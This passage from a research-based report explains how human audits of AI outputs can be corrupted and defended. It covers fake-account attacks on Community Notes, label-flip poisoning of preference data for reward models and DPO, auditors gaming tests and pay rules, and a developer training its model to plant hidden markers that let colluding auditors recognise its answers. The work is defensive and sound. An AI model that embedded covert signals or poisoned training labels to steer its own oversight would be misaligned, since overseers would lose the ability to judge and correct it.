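Bridging hinders crude attacks, since a thousand votes from one side achieve little. But the program infers people's viewpoints from their ratings, which an attacker can fake. Selvam and colleagues simulated such an attack on real data. They had 100 fake accounts each rate 100 existing notes to imitate users at different points on the scale. The accounts could then all support the same note and look like people from opposing camps who agreed.

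Fewer than ten well-chosen ratings would have lifted 7.0% to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores over the threshold. Among all notes below the threshold, the share was 27.2% to 31.6%. No note with a score under −0.05 could have been lifted over the threshold with so few ratings. An attack with ten accounts would cost about $30, mostly for the phone plans needed to register them. Selvam and colleagues also found that a "not helpful" rating can occasionally raise a note's score. If the note's supporters are all on one side, a "not helpful" rating from an even more extreme user on that side tilts the line and raises its middle.

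These numbers describe the rating equation alone, and X has other safeguards. It looks for accounts that keep rating the same notes and requires at least four helpful ratings from each side of the scale. An attacker with accounts on both sides easily meets the second requirement. Following this research, X also began to calculate a second score using only ratings it had requested from users, and it does not show a note if the two scores differ too much. If X asks a random 1% of users, an attacker needs about 100 times as many accounts, which raises the cost to about $3,000. That estimate comes from a cost formula, not a test against real attackers, and the sum is still small for a government or a large company.

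Attackers may instead want to keep accurate notes from appearing. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran the published algorithm on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes, so they knew how helpful each note really was. When about 20% of raters coordinated against helpful notes from one side, all of those notes stayed hidden and the other side's notes were unaffected. If honest raters were polarized or preferred to rate notes from certain sides, as few as 5% of raters acting together could be enough to hide nine in ten of the targeted notes.

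The algorithm excludes raters who match the final decision less than two thirds of the time. In the simulation, this filter worked well while bad raters were rare. But when about 12% of raters voted down every helpful note, they shifted the final decisions so far that their votes matched often enough to pass the filter. A coalition can exploit the same weakness in Dawid-Skene. The percentages are not forecasts for the real site, because the simulated raters behaved as the algorithm assumes. X has also added safeguards since.

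*Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) suggests giving raters different weights. In the current model, everyone counts equally after adjusting for viewpoint and leniency. A new account starts as neutral, which makes its opinion especially valuable. The proposed model replaces a note's estimated quality, *i*ₙ, with ρᵤ × *i*ₙ, where ρᵤ measures how closely a user's ratings follow the notes' estimated quality once the effect of viewpoint is removed. Dawid-Skene doesn't remove that effect, so it would also reward a partisan who merely votes with a like-minded majority.

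In a test on 45 million real ratings, the new version needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to reach the same accuracy on widely seen notes, where accuracy means closeness to the model's own final scores. It also reduced the effect of simulated attacks. But it gives more weight to people who agree with the estimated quality, so someone who notices an error that everyone else misses may lose influence.

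Bridging removes errors that divide people along the scale it uses, such as left to right. Those errors are a large part of the problem for a note about an election. A wrong but plausible drug dose, however, will probably convince people on the left as easily as people on the right, and bridging would count their agreement as strong evidence that the answer is correct. To use bridging for medical answers, an organizer would need a scale on which auditors disagree about medicine, such as one that separates pharmacists from surgeons.

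### Training on verdicts that someone may have flipped

When verdicts are used as training data, the organizer has to limit the damage that false verdicts do to the model. Developers often show an auditor two answers and ask which is better. An attacker can flip the verdict so that the worse answer is recorded as the preferred one.

Such flips can be hard to notice, and an organizer who checks only accuracy could miss a serious weakening of the training signal. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained reward models, which predict human preferences, on data with randomly flipped labels. With 10% of labels flipped, the smaller model's accuracy at picking the preferred answer fell by only 0.9 percentage points. But the gap between its scores for the better and the worse answer shrank steadily as more labels were flipped, and halved at about 16%. The larger model's gap halved at about 33%.

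Much of the research on robust training deals with labels flipped at random, whereas a malicious auditor would flip the labels that do the most harm. *CompassDPO* (2026), for example, flipped up to 30% of labels at random, and every method it tested got worse as the share rose, though some did so more slowly.

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, allow for auditors who deliberately flip labels. Their method gives each label its own correction term and penalizes these terms, so that only labels that clash badly with the rest get a nonzero correction. They prove that the method recovers the true preferences as the dataset grows, provided that the number of false labels grows more slowly than the dataset. For example, the guarantee would cover 100 false labels among 10,000 and 1,000 among a million, if that pattern continued.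 The guarantee does not cover cases where a fixed share of auditors lies, even 1%.

*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) models how likely each label is to be flipped. With unlimited data, its training method gives the same result as training on clean labels, provided the flips follow the modelled process. That assumption may be reasonable for honest confusion, but a liar can flip labels in a different pattern. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) instead requires that contaminated labels hardly change what the model learns. It notes that more than 20% of the labels in preference datasets may be wrong.

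Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, offer a guarantee that holds for any choice of up to *K* flipped labels. They study direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. For a simple type of model, they can calculate beforehand how much flipping each pair's label would affect training. Their method removes the *K* pairs with the largest potential effect, whether or not anyone has tampered with them. A gentler version keeps those pairs but reduces their weight.

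The guarantee limits how far each training step can deviate from the step that clean data would produce. The limit has two parts, one for the honest data that the method discards and one for flipped labels among the pairs it keeps. The guarantee weakens as the share of flipped labels grows, with no fixed cutoff. In the worst case, with 30% of labels flipped, the permitted deviation is larger than the largest step that clean data could produce, so the attacker could in theory reverse the direction of training. Real data can give a tighter limit.

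Yang and colleagues tested the method on 160,000 pairs with 30% of the labels flipped, which they describe as a severe stress test. When the attacker flipped the pairs with the largest potential effect, removing those pairs reduced the trained model's distance from a model trained on clean data from 0.155 to 0.018. When the attacker chose flips to steer the model towards a particular target, the best version of the method reduced the distance only to 0.118, from 0.130 for ordinary DPO with the same added limit on how far the model could move. With fewer flips, discarding good data could do more harm than the attack. The proofs do not cover large neural networks, and the only evidence about those comes from preliminary experiments with small models.

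The organizer also has to know the maximum number of flips. The guarantee no longer holds if the true number is higher than *K*, but setting *K* too high makes the method needlessly discard or discount honest verdicts. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) considers an attacker who sees each honest label before deciding whether to flip it, and also requires a known upper limit. An organizer could estimate one by re-auditing a random sample of the training labels.

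All these methods are meant to recover what the model would have learned from honest labels. If honest auditors prefer a persuasive wrong answer, the methods treat that preference as clean data, and the model will learn it even if the defence against flipped labels is perfect.

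## Testing auditors on known answers and keeping a record

The methods for combining verdicts estimate each auditor's reliability from the votes themselves, so a coalition or a widely shared mistake can distort the estimates. Planted test items provide more direct evidence because the organizer already knows the correct verdicts.

A single entrance test is not enough. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) credits David Evans of the online education company Udacity with the objection that students may grade carefully to qualify as graders and then stop trying. If any output could be a test, auditors have a reason to stay careful.

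### Where the known answers come from

Re-audits are the best source of test items. Once a better method has settled the correct verdict on an output, the organizer can use that output to test other auditors. It contains a real mistake, so it doesn't look out of place. But re-audits supply few of these items. In the invented case of 1,000 medical answers, the typical re-audit of 400 answers found only 41 wrong ones.

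It takes less work to make a test item by putting an error into a correct answer, such as a wrong drug dose. The correct verdict is then certain, but the planted error may be much easier to spot than the AI's own errors. For example, the workers hired by Hosking and colleagues missed most factual errors, but they would have looked nearly perfect in a test made up only of replies written for a different request.

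A model can also help choose the test items. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) study work in which people pick the better of two AI answers. Many such pairs make poor test items because neither answer is clearly better, as with two similar accounts of the history of the bed. The researchers therefore select the pairs on which a reward model is most certain. On most of the six datasets they tried, the model's choice matched the recorded preference for over 90% of the most certain tenth of pairs. They suggest that experts then check the selection.

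That check is important because a persuasive wrong answer could fool people and also get a high score from the reward model trained on their preferences. The answer key would then contain a false verdict, and an auditor who noticed the mistake would fail the test. The same can happen if the organizer treats unanimous past verdicts as known answers.

Steinhardt and colleagues point out that test sets, which rely on known answers, do not suit open-ended tasks with several equally good results. An organizer can sometimes get around this by asking a narrower question. For example, the organizer could ask whether a medical answer names a dangerous dose instead of whether it is helpful, which may be a matter of taste.

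### Setting the pass mark

Suppose the organizer plants ten wrong answers and requires an auditor to catch at least five. An auditor who catches 80% of such answers fails 0.6% of the time. A free rider who approves every answer catches none and always fails. But someone who flips a coin for each verdict passes 62% of the time.

A higher mark stops more coin-flippers but also fails more honest auditors. With only ten items, no mark separates the two groups well, while thirty items do much better:

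| Planted wrong answers | Pass mark | Honest auditor fails | Coin-flipper survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.6% | 62% |
| 10 | 7 | 12% | 17% |
| 30 | 19 | 0.9% | 10% |
| 30 | 20 | 2.6% | 4.9% |

Even with a threshold of 20 out of 30, the organizer would wrongly fail two or three of every 100 honest auditors. A second test before any dismissal would reduce that to fewer than one in 1,000.

An auditor who rejects everything would pass all these tests, so the organizer also has to plant correct answers. With 30 of those as well and the same pass mark, a coin-flipper passes both halves 0.2% of the time. An honest auditor who is right 80% of the time fails one or both halves about 5% of the time.

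Matching a test's difficulty to real work can make more honest auditors fail. In the invented case, three in ten wrong answers are plausible to every ordinary auditor. If the organizer copies that mix into a test of ten, an honest auditor has to catch five of the other seven and fails 15% of the time instead of 0.6%. The three plausible answers don't help separate careful auditors from careless ones, since both miss them. They are still worth planting, as long as they don't count towards the pass mark, because an auditor who catches them can spot errors that the others can't.

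Auditors can also adjust their effort to the test. Liu and colleagues analyse a bonus for reaching a pass mark. If auditors always worked equally hard, adding test items would very quickly remove luck from the result. But an auditor who is confident of passing can work less carefully, which brings the result close to the pass mark again. The variance of the result then shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*) for *n* test items. Going from 30 items to 120 cuts it by a factor of about 2.4. Liu and colleagues recommend a few tens of items, up to about a hundred.

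A malicious auditor may pass any such test. An auditor who judges everything honestly except one company's outputs will fail only if the organizer has planted wrong outputs from that company. Planted items therefore catch carelessness better than they catch selective lying.

### Keeping test items secret

Test items lose their value once auditors can recognize them, which is easiest when the format differs from that of ordinary items. Surveys often include instructions such as "please select the first option", but following one shows only that the respondent read it.

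Liu and colleagues compared such instructed checks with hidden ones. They recruited 90 people through Prolific, and each chose the safer answer in nine pairs, two of which were tests. Half the participants had tests with an explicit instruction, and the other half had the same pairs without it. Anyone in either group who got both tests right earned a bonus worth half the base pay.

| Type of test | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, if both tests right | If at least one test wrong |
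|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Instructed | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The hidden tests separated good work from bad by 11 percentage points instead of seven, but with 45 people in each group and seven pairs per person, that advantage could be due to chance. The experiment also had no group without tests, so it cannot show whether the tests made anyone more careful.

Auditors can also recognize test items that are reused too often. Suppose 100 auditors each judge 90 real outputs and ten planted ones. Three auditors judge each real output, but the organizer has only 20 planted items, so about 50 auditors see each of them. If ten auditors compare notes, they can conclude that any output at least four of them have seen is a test. They would identify about 17 of the 20, and could then judge those carefully and pass everything else without reading it. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research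 on such attacks as a reason to use plenty of test items.

To remove the clue, the organizer has to retire each planted item after three auditors have seen it. That takes about 333 items instead of 20, and each needs a reliable verdict. The organizer also has to report test results in batches, because an auditor who loses money right after a particular verdict will know which output was the test.

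### Reputation scores

A reputation score turns these results into a running record. The usual form is a moving average:

new score = (1 − *w*) × old score + *w* × latest result

The result is 1 for a correct verdict on a checked output and 0 for a wrong one, and *w* sets how quickly older results lose weight in the score. If *w* is 0.1 and an auditor with a score of 0.80 starts failing every check, the score falls below 0.50 after five checks. But chance typically moves an honest auditor's score by about 0.09 in either direction. If *w* is 0.02, the typical swing is only 0.04, but the same fall takes 24 failed checks.

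The organizer should keep one score for wrong outputs and another for correct ones, because overall accuracy can favour a free rider.

#### Spending trust on one verdict

An auditor can build up a good score and then lie about the one output that matters. If *w* is 0.02, a single wrong verdict lowers a score of 0.80 only to 0.784. If the organizer re-audits one in ten verdicts, and an auditor caught lying would lose £200 in withheld pay and future work, the expected loss from lying is £20. The auditor would therefore gain, on average, by accepting a £25 bribe.

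The remedy is to re-audit every verdict on the most important outputs, however good the auditor's score. The expected loss then rises to £200. The organizer can also cap the weight that any score can earn and withhold some pay until the re-audit. These measures require more skilled work, and honest auditors have to wait for some of their pay.

#### Returning under a new name

An auditor with a bad score can abandon their account and open another. If newcomers start at 0.70 and the organizer excludes auditors at 0.50, anyone who has fallen to 0.60 gains by starting again. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick argued in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001) that when new identities are free, a community has to distrust newcomers, because any of them could be a former cheat.

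In an audit, this means starting newcomers at the lowest permitted score, with low pay or close checking until they have proved themselves. This also penalises honest newcomers, and some will not join. Friedman and Resnick also considered identifiers that a person can obtain only once. These would let newcomers start with more trust, but somebody has to issue them, which brings back the drawbacks of identity checks.

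#### Doing only easy work

Suppose two equally able auditors judge 95% of easy outputs correctly and 50% of hard ones. One picks only easy outputs and scores 95%, while the other takes an even mix and scores about 73%. The organizer can stop auditors from raising their scores this way by assigning outputs at random, though a pharmacist may then have to judge outputs about surgery. Separate scores for each subject would help, but each subject would need its own set of planted items.

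The organizer can also adjust for difficulty by comparing auditors who judged the same outputs. This takes more verdicts per output, and it works only if the organizer knows the correct verdicts. If the organizer treats the majority's verdict as correct, an output that nearly everyone misjudges will look easy, and the few who judged it correctly will lose points.

### Paying auditors for agreement

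Checks against known answers cover only part of the work. To pay for quality on the rest, an organizer can compare auditors' verdicts. The simplest rule pays both auditors when their verdicts match. In the invented case, two honest auditors agree on 69% of the answers, but an auditor who passes everything agrees with an honest colleague on 76%, because honest auditors pass 76% of the answers. This rule therefore pays an auditor more for passing everything unread than for auditing honestly, even when everyone else is honest.

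Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, proposed a better rule, which they called peer prediction. The organizer treats each verdict as a forecast of what another auditor will say. In the invented case, a second honest auditor rejects 34% of the answers that the first rejects and 20% of those that the first passes. A rejection therefore counts as a forecast of 34%, and a pass as a forecast of 20%. The organizer pays for the forecast with a proper scoring rule, a formula under which people earn most on average by forecasting what they really expect. One such formula pays £1 minus the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the second auditor rejects the answer and 0 otherwise. The first auditor's payments are:

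| First auditor's verdict | Second auditor rejects | Second auditor passes |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | 57p | 88p |
| Pass | 37p | 96p |

If the first auditor believes an answer is wrong and expects the second to judge honestly, rejecting the answer earns the first auditor 77p on average, about 2p more than passing it. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that no auditor can gain by being the only one to change their behaviour.

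Passing everything is also an equilibrium, because if one auditor does it, the other earns 96p by passing an answer and 88p by rejecting it. This equilibrium is uninformative, since the verdicts no longer depend on the answers, but it pays 96p per answer, compared with an average of 82p for honest work. Rejecting everything is another uninformative equilibrium, though it pays only 57p.

Such a rule is easy to get wrong. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which compares ways of using AI agents for economic theory, reports that one of them tried to design a peer-prediction scheme for honest grading. Its internal reviewer rejected the scheme because the score did not depend on what the grader had observed, so honesty could not raise it.

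Dasgupta and Ghosh propose a payment rule that doesn't reward auditors for agreeing without checking the outputs. In a simple version, an auditor earns £1 for matching a colleague's verdict on the same output and loses £1 for matching that colleague's verdict on a different output. Two auditors who pass everything match both times, so they earn nothing. Honest auditors match more often on the same output than on different ones, so they earn money on average.

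Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that careful, honest work is the best-paid equilibrium under their rule. Their proof assumes that a diligent auditor is right at least half the time and that someone who makes no effort can only guess at random. In the invented case, honest auditors earn an average of only 5p per verdict. To raise that to £1, the organizer would have to set each reward and penalty at £20, and auditors' pay would then vary widely, mostly because of luck.

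In *A Misreport- and Collusion-Proof Crowdsourcing Mechanism without Quality Verification*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2020) instead pay workers according to the quality they report for themselves, and set the pay and the number of tasks so that workers gain nothing by lying. The researchers tested this only in simulations. Their model assumes that each worker's quality is fixed, so it cannot represent a free rider who could do better by trying.

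#### Borderline cases

The payment rules above treat an auditor's impression as either "right" or "wrong", but real impressions come in degrees. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) shows mathematically that this changes the incentives. Suppose graders have to pass essays above a standard set slightly higher than average. A grader who thinks an essay just meets the standard expects only a 48% chance that a colleague will agree, so a grader who is paid for agreement should fail the essay. As more graders do this, the standard rises and the next group of borderline essays fails too, until every grader fails every essay.

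Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule avoids that collapse, but the organizer cannot choose the standard. When quality and errors follow a bell curve, the graders drift towards passing half the essays, whatever standard the organizer announced. That would be a poor result for an audit in which nine out of ten outputs are correct. Frongillo and colleagues suggest asking for more detailed verdicts, such as low, medium and high, and converting them to pass or fail afterwards. In their model, this lets the organizer choose from a wider range of standards that graders won't drift away from.

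### Shared shortcuts and occasional checks

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, make a more basic objection. Auditors can agree on more than a constant verdict, because they can all see an output's length, formatting or spelling at a glance. Suppose half the answers in the invented case are long, length has nothing to do with correctness, and two auditors reject exactly the long ones. This is what each would earn per verdict:

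| What both auditors do | Plain agreement | Peer prediction | Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge honestly | 69p | 82p | 5p |
| Pass everything | 100p | 96p | 0p |
| Reject the long answers | 100p | 76p | 50p |

Auditors who take the shortcut earn ten times as much as honest ones under the rule designed to stop blind agreement. Under the original peer-prediction rule they earn slightly less than honest ones, but they also save the effort of reading. Gao and colleagues prove that if the organizer does not know beforehand how auditors' reports are related, no rule based only on those reports can always make honesty the best-paid choice. Such a rule cannot distinguish agreement about quality from agreement about something irrelevant.

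It is unclear whether people find these shortcuts. Gao and colleagues cite several experiments in which participants paid by peer prediction reported truthfully, and one in which they colluded on uninformative answers. Auditors may also converge on such answers without planning to, since an output's length and confident tone already influence honest auditors.

The alternative that Gao and colleagues propose is to pay a flat amount for most verdicts and compare a random few with a trusted judgment. Honest work pays if:

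chance of a check × extra reward for honest work when checked > cost of the effort

Suppose reading an answer properly takes time worth 20p. When the organizer checks a verdict, it pays £5 for passing a correct answer and £45 for rejecting a wrong one, because correct answers are nine times as common. An honest auditor in the invented case earns an average of £6.12 per check, while someone who passes everything, rejects everything or flips a coin earns £4.50. To make the extra £1.62 cover the reading time, the organizer has to check slightly more than 12% of verdicts, or about one in eight. Doubling the rewards would halve that share.

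Dasgupta and Ghosh reject both planted items and random checks as very wasteful on a large scale. Gao and colleagues reach almost the opposite conclusion. They compare flat pay plus checks with peer prediction plus checks, and prove that the flat-pay scheme never needs more checks to make honesty the best choice. The proof covers every widely applicable peer-prediction rule they know of. Peer prediction has to move a whole group away from an easy shortcut, while under flat pay each auditor's decision doesn't depend on what the others do.

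Their result leaves the question of cost open, because they assume the organizer doesn't mind how much it pays out. This is reasonable for points or course grades, and they report that a similar scheme worked well over three years in a large university class. When the rewards are real money, an organizer that checks less has to pay larger rewards. But auditors of AI outputs can take obvious shortcuts, so the case for some checking is strong even if it is expensive.

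### Detecting chatbot answers without known answers

Copying a chatbot is an even better shortcut for auditors, because the copied verdicts agree with one another and are often right. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) adapts peer prediction to this problem. The organizer has a chatbot judge the same outputs and groups them by its verdict. Within each group, the organizer rewards two auditors for giving matching verdicts on the same output and penalizes them for giving matching verdicts on different outputs.

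Suppose the organizer scores auditors only on outputs that its chatbot passed. Auditors who copied an identical chatbot will have passed all of them, so their verdicts match just as often on different outputs as on the same one, and they score zero. Honest auditors sometimes reject one of these outputs. If they tend to reject the same ones, they score above zero for information that the chatbot did not supply.

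The researchers tested the method on two collections of human labels. One had 3,459 social-media comments that Mechanical Turk workers had rated as hateful, offensive or toxic. In the other, people recruited through Prolific made 10,461 comparisons of AI answers, a task closer to auditing. Nobody knew which of the original workers had cheated, so the researchers added simulated cheats. They replaced up to 20% of the workers with simulated ones who submitted GPT-4's labels, up to 20% with ones who labelled at random, and up to 20% with ones who nearly always gave the most common label.

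They then measured how often a method ranked a randomly chosen original worker above a randomly chosen cheat. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | AI answers, average | AI answers, worst tenth of trials at or below | Toxicity labels, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agreement | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Dawid-Skene | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| Agreement minus chance | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.89 |
| New method | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.91 |

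The new method helped most on the comparisons of AI answers, where the older methods sometimes ranked cheats above honest workers. It made little difference on the toxicity labels, and Dawid-Skene often did better when there were no chatbot users. In most of the tests, running the organizer's chatbot on half the outputs was enough to beat ordinary agreement minus chance.

The method works best when the organizer uses the same chatbot as the cheats. When Zhang and colleagues used a different model, copied labels often still shared a lot of information with human ones. The method can also miss an auditor who reads the output and then mixes in the chatbot's verdict, for instance by rejecting anything that either the auditor or the chatbot would reject. Some original workers scored below the average cheat, perhaps because they had difficult items or had also cheated. A low score therefore justifies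 investigating an auditor but not withholding their pay.

More recent work applies peer prediction to the AI systems themselves. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), one language model predicts a second model's answer with and without seeing a third model's answer. Comparing the two predictions can show how informative the third model is, but not how people would respond to being paid by such a rule.

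### When the auditor who disagrees is right

Paying auditors for agreement is most harmful when nearly all of them make the same mistake. Suppose one auditor in the invented case has the drug database and correctly rejects 24 of the 30 plausible wrong answers, while all the others pass them. Under plain agreement, this auditor earns nothing for those 24 verdicts but would have earned £1 for each of those answers by wrongly passing it.

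More sophisticated rules have the same flaw. Under peer prediction, the auditor gets 88p for each of the 24 rejections but would get 96p for going along with the mistake. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, an ordinary honest auditor earns about £50 for judging all 1,000 answers, while the auditor with the database, the best in the group, earns about £39, over a fifth less. That auditor could make up the difference by ignoring the database. The proof that honesty pays best does not apply here because it assumes that diligent auditors are usually right, and on these 30 answers they are always wrong.

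*A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) presents a scoring rule designed to protect honest minorities. Like the surprisingly popular method, it compares people's answers with their predictions of how others will answer, but it uses the comparison to score each person. Suppose 10% of auditors reject an output, but the group expected only 5% to do so. Those who rejected it then score well, even though most auditors passed it. If the group expected 20%, they score badly, whether or not they are right. Prelec's guarantee covers the score truthful people can expect on average, so it does not protect them on every output.

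The rule also needs many people to judge each output. Dasgupta and Ghosh point out that a later version for small groups lost an important safeguard, because it pays the maximum when everyone gives the same verdict without examining the output.

Checks against the ground truth reverse the incentive. Under the scheme that checks one verdict in eight and pays £45 for catching a wrong answer, the 24 extra rejections would earn the auditor with the database about £135 on average. This works only if the checkers can also recognize the plausible errors. If they can't, the auditor gets nothing for those rejections and misses out on £5 whenever a check covers one of them.

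An organizer can correct such mistakes more easily by letting auditors appeal when they fail a test or lose pay. If several auditors with good records fail the same planted item, the answer key may be wrong. But an appeal reveals which output was the test, so the organizer has to replace that item even if the appeal fails.

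## Assigning and re-checking work so that it cannot be steered

Tests and pay influence how auditors behave across many outputs. But someone who wants a false verdict may care about only one output, such as the answer that decides whether a product can go on sale. The organizer should assume that this attacker will look for a way around the audit's rules and knows all of them, because auditors talk and open schemes publish theirs. The organizer can still keep secret who judges which output, how the other auditors vote and which verdicts will be re-checked.

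### Random assignment

If auditors choose their own work and three of them judge each output, two colluders can both choose the output they care about and outvote the third auditor. If the organizer draws the three at random, even ten colluders among 100 auditors get a majority only 2.6% of the time, as in the earlier example of a liar with ten accounts.

The draw has to be final, because a developer who can withdraw a rejected answer and resubmit it in slightly different words gets a new panel each time. After 27 attempts, the developer has an even chance of having had a panel with a colluding majority. The organizer therefore has to treat near-copies as the same output and keep the first verdict. The organizer could also cheat by repeating the draw until it produces a panel they like. To prevent this, the organizer can publish a numbered list of auditors and let a later public lottery determine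 who is drawn.

Random assignment doesn't prevent bribes paid after the draw, so the panel's names should stay secret until all its verdicts are submitted. Random assignment also sends some outputs to people who know little about the subject, so expert audits need some matching of auditors to outputs. But matching usually relies on auditors' own reports of their knowledge and interests, and they can lie about both.

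#### What it costs in expertise

Academic conferences face the same problem when they assign papers to reviewers. A program typically gives each reviewer-paper pair a similarity score, based on the reviewer's publications and stated interest in the paper, and picks the assignment with the highest total score. A reviewer can declare an interest in a friend's paper to get it accepted, or in a rival's paper to get it rejected.

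Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments*, limit the chance that any reviewer gets any particular paper. Their program chooses these chances to maximize:

sum of *S*(*r*, *p*) × *F*(*r*, *p*), over all reviewers *r* and papers *p*

Here *S* is the similarity score and *F* is the chance that reviewer *r* gets paper *p*. Each paper's chances must add up to the number of reviewers it needs, each reviewer's chances cannot add up to more than a normal workload, and no chance can exceed the cap. A second program then draws an actual assignment with exactly these chances.

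Suppose a paper needs one reviewer, and the two best candidates have scores of 10 and 8. The usual program always picks the candidate with the higher score. If each candidate's chance of getting the paper is capped at 50%, each gets it half the time, so the average score is 9, or 90% of the best possible. An attacker who fakes the highest score then gets the paper only half the time.

The loss of similarity was similar on data from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference with 911 papers and, in this dataset, 2,435 reviewers. With three reviewers per paper and a 50% cap on each reviewer's chance of getting a given paper, the assignment kept 90.8% of the highest possible total similarity. Jecmen and colleagues then simulated a reviewer who declared an interest in only one paper. Under the usual program, which has no cap, the reviewer with the eighth-highest text similarity to the paper always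 got it by cheating this way, but never without declaring an interest. The hundredth-ranked reviewer succeeded more than a quarter of the time. The cap kept every reviewer's chance at or below 50%. It sometimes slightly raised the chance for reviewers from unrelated fields, because more people could be assigned each paper.

The similarity scores come from comparing texts, so a 9% lower total does not necessarily mean the reviews are 9% worse. Nobody can measure how much cheating the cap would prevent at a real conference, because nobody knows which reviewers cheat.

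The cap applies to individuals, so two colluders could still both get the same paper up to half the time. Jecmen and colleagues add a rule that two reviewers from the same group, such as the same university, never judge the same paper. When they sorted the ICLR reviewers into random groups of 15, this rule did not reduce similarity below what the cap alone allowed. With three groups of 811, the assignment kept 99.1% of that similarity. The rule may also reduce shared errors, since colleagues' opinions may not be independent. But the organizer has to know which reviewers belong to the same group, and the method does not address reviewers who agree to favour each other after the assignment.

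### Hiding the source of an output

Auditors who don't know which company's AI system wrote an answer can't easily favour a friend or punish a rival. Hiding the source (blinding) also keeps honest auditors' prejudices from affecting their marks. In the study by Shekar and colleagues, for example, physicians marked answers down when they knew an AI had written them.

Blinding fails if the developer helps colluders recognize its outputs. A developer could train its model to use an unusual word in the second sentence of every answer, or send the colluders copies of the answers. The organizer can remove hidden markers by having another AI system reword all the answers. However, rewording may correct errors or introduce new ones, so auditors would no longer be judging what users see. Rewording also doesn't help if the colluders have the original answers and can recognize their content.

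Blinding should also hide the auditors' names from the developer, who could otherwise bribe or threaten them. Published data can undo this. In peer review, for example, if a conference publishes its similarity scores and the program that assigned the papers, anyone can rerun the program and find out who reviewed each one. Jecmen and colleagues point out that a random draw prevents this, because the data then reveal only each reviewer's chance of getting the paper. With that chance capped at 50%, authors could never be certain who had reviewed their work.

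### Keeping votes secret

Auditors who can see earlier votes may copy them to save work, or change their minds because a colleague disagrees. Secret voting prevents both, as long as the auditors don't talk to one another. Its effect on an auditor who lies is less obvious.

Keeping auditors' votes secret from one another makes liars easier to find afterwards. Suppose two honest auditors and one liar judge a detectable wrong answer from the invented medical case, and the liar wants it to pass. Each honest auditor rejects it 80% of the time, so there is a 36% chance that at least one of them passes it by mistake and the liar wins. Hiding the votes doesn't change that figure. But a liar who votes last and can see the other votes knows when the attempt has failed, and in those 64% of cases can reject the answer too and keep a clean record. If the votes are secret, the liar has to vote to pass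 every time, and 64% of the time ends up as the only auditor who passed a wrong answer.

Secret votes do not stop auditors who agreed beforehand how to vote. Auditors who have promised to pass everything from one developer do not need to see anyone else's vote.

### Sealed votes that auditors reveal together

A central organizer can keep votes secret by collecting them privately, but the auditors then have to trust the organizer not to leak or alter them. A decentralized audit can use a commit-reveal scheme instead. It relies on a cryptographic hash function, which turns any text into a short code that is practically impossible to convert back:

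1. Each auditor writes down the output's number, their own name, their verdict and a long random number.
2. The auditor puts all of this through the hash function and publishes the code.
3. Once everyone has published a code, the auditors reveal their verdicts and random numbers.
4. Anyone can then run the function again and check that each verdict matches its code.

Without the random number, an onlooker could calculate the codes for "pass" and "reject" and see which one the auditor had published. Including the auditor's name prevents a free rider from copying a colleague's code and later copying the revealed verdict.

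The scheme stops auditors from copying votes or changing their own after seeing the others, and it stops the organizer from altering votes unnoticed. An auditor can still refuse to reveal a vote that now looks embarrassing, so the penalty for not revealing must be at least as large as the penalty for the worst possible verdict.

Revealing the votes can also make bribery easier, because a briber can check whether the auditor voted as agreed. A secret ballot would prevent this check, but it requires either a trusted organizer to count the votes or more complicated cryptography. An organizer can use commit-reveal if copying is the main concern, but should avoid publishing individual votes if bribery is.

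### Surprise re-checks

Random re-audits, which measure how often auditors are wrong, can also deter lying. A false verdict does not pay if:

chance of detection × penalty > gain from the false verdict

With a 10% chance of detection and a penalty of £500, an auditor who cares only about money will refuse any bribe below £50. That is enough to prevent bribery when a false verdict is worth £10 to the attacker, as it might be for 999 of 1,000 outputs. But the remaining output might decide whether a company can sell its product, making a false pass worth £50,000. The company could then offer the auditor £1,000, and both would expect to profit. Even if the organizer were certain to re-check that verdict, the auditor would lose only £500 and keep the bribe.

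Raising the penalty to £50,000 is rarely possible, because auditors can lose only what they have. The organizer can instead re-check verdicts before acting on them, so that a false verdict is worthless to the attacker if the re-check exposes it. If *p* is the chance of detection, *L* the penalty and *V* the value of the false verdict, the attacker has to offer at least *p* × *L* to make the risk worthwhile for the auditor, but gains *V* only with probability 1 − *p*. Bribery then loses money if:

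*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *V*, which is the same as *p* > *V* / (*V* + *L*)

With a penalty of £500, the organizer needs these chances of detection:

| Value of a false verdict to the attacker | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| £10 | 2% |
| £500 | 50% |
| £50,000 | 99% |

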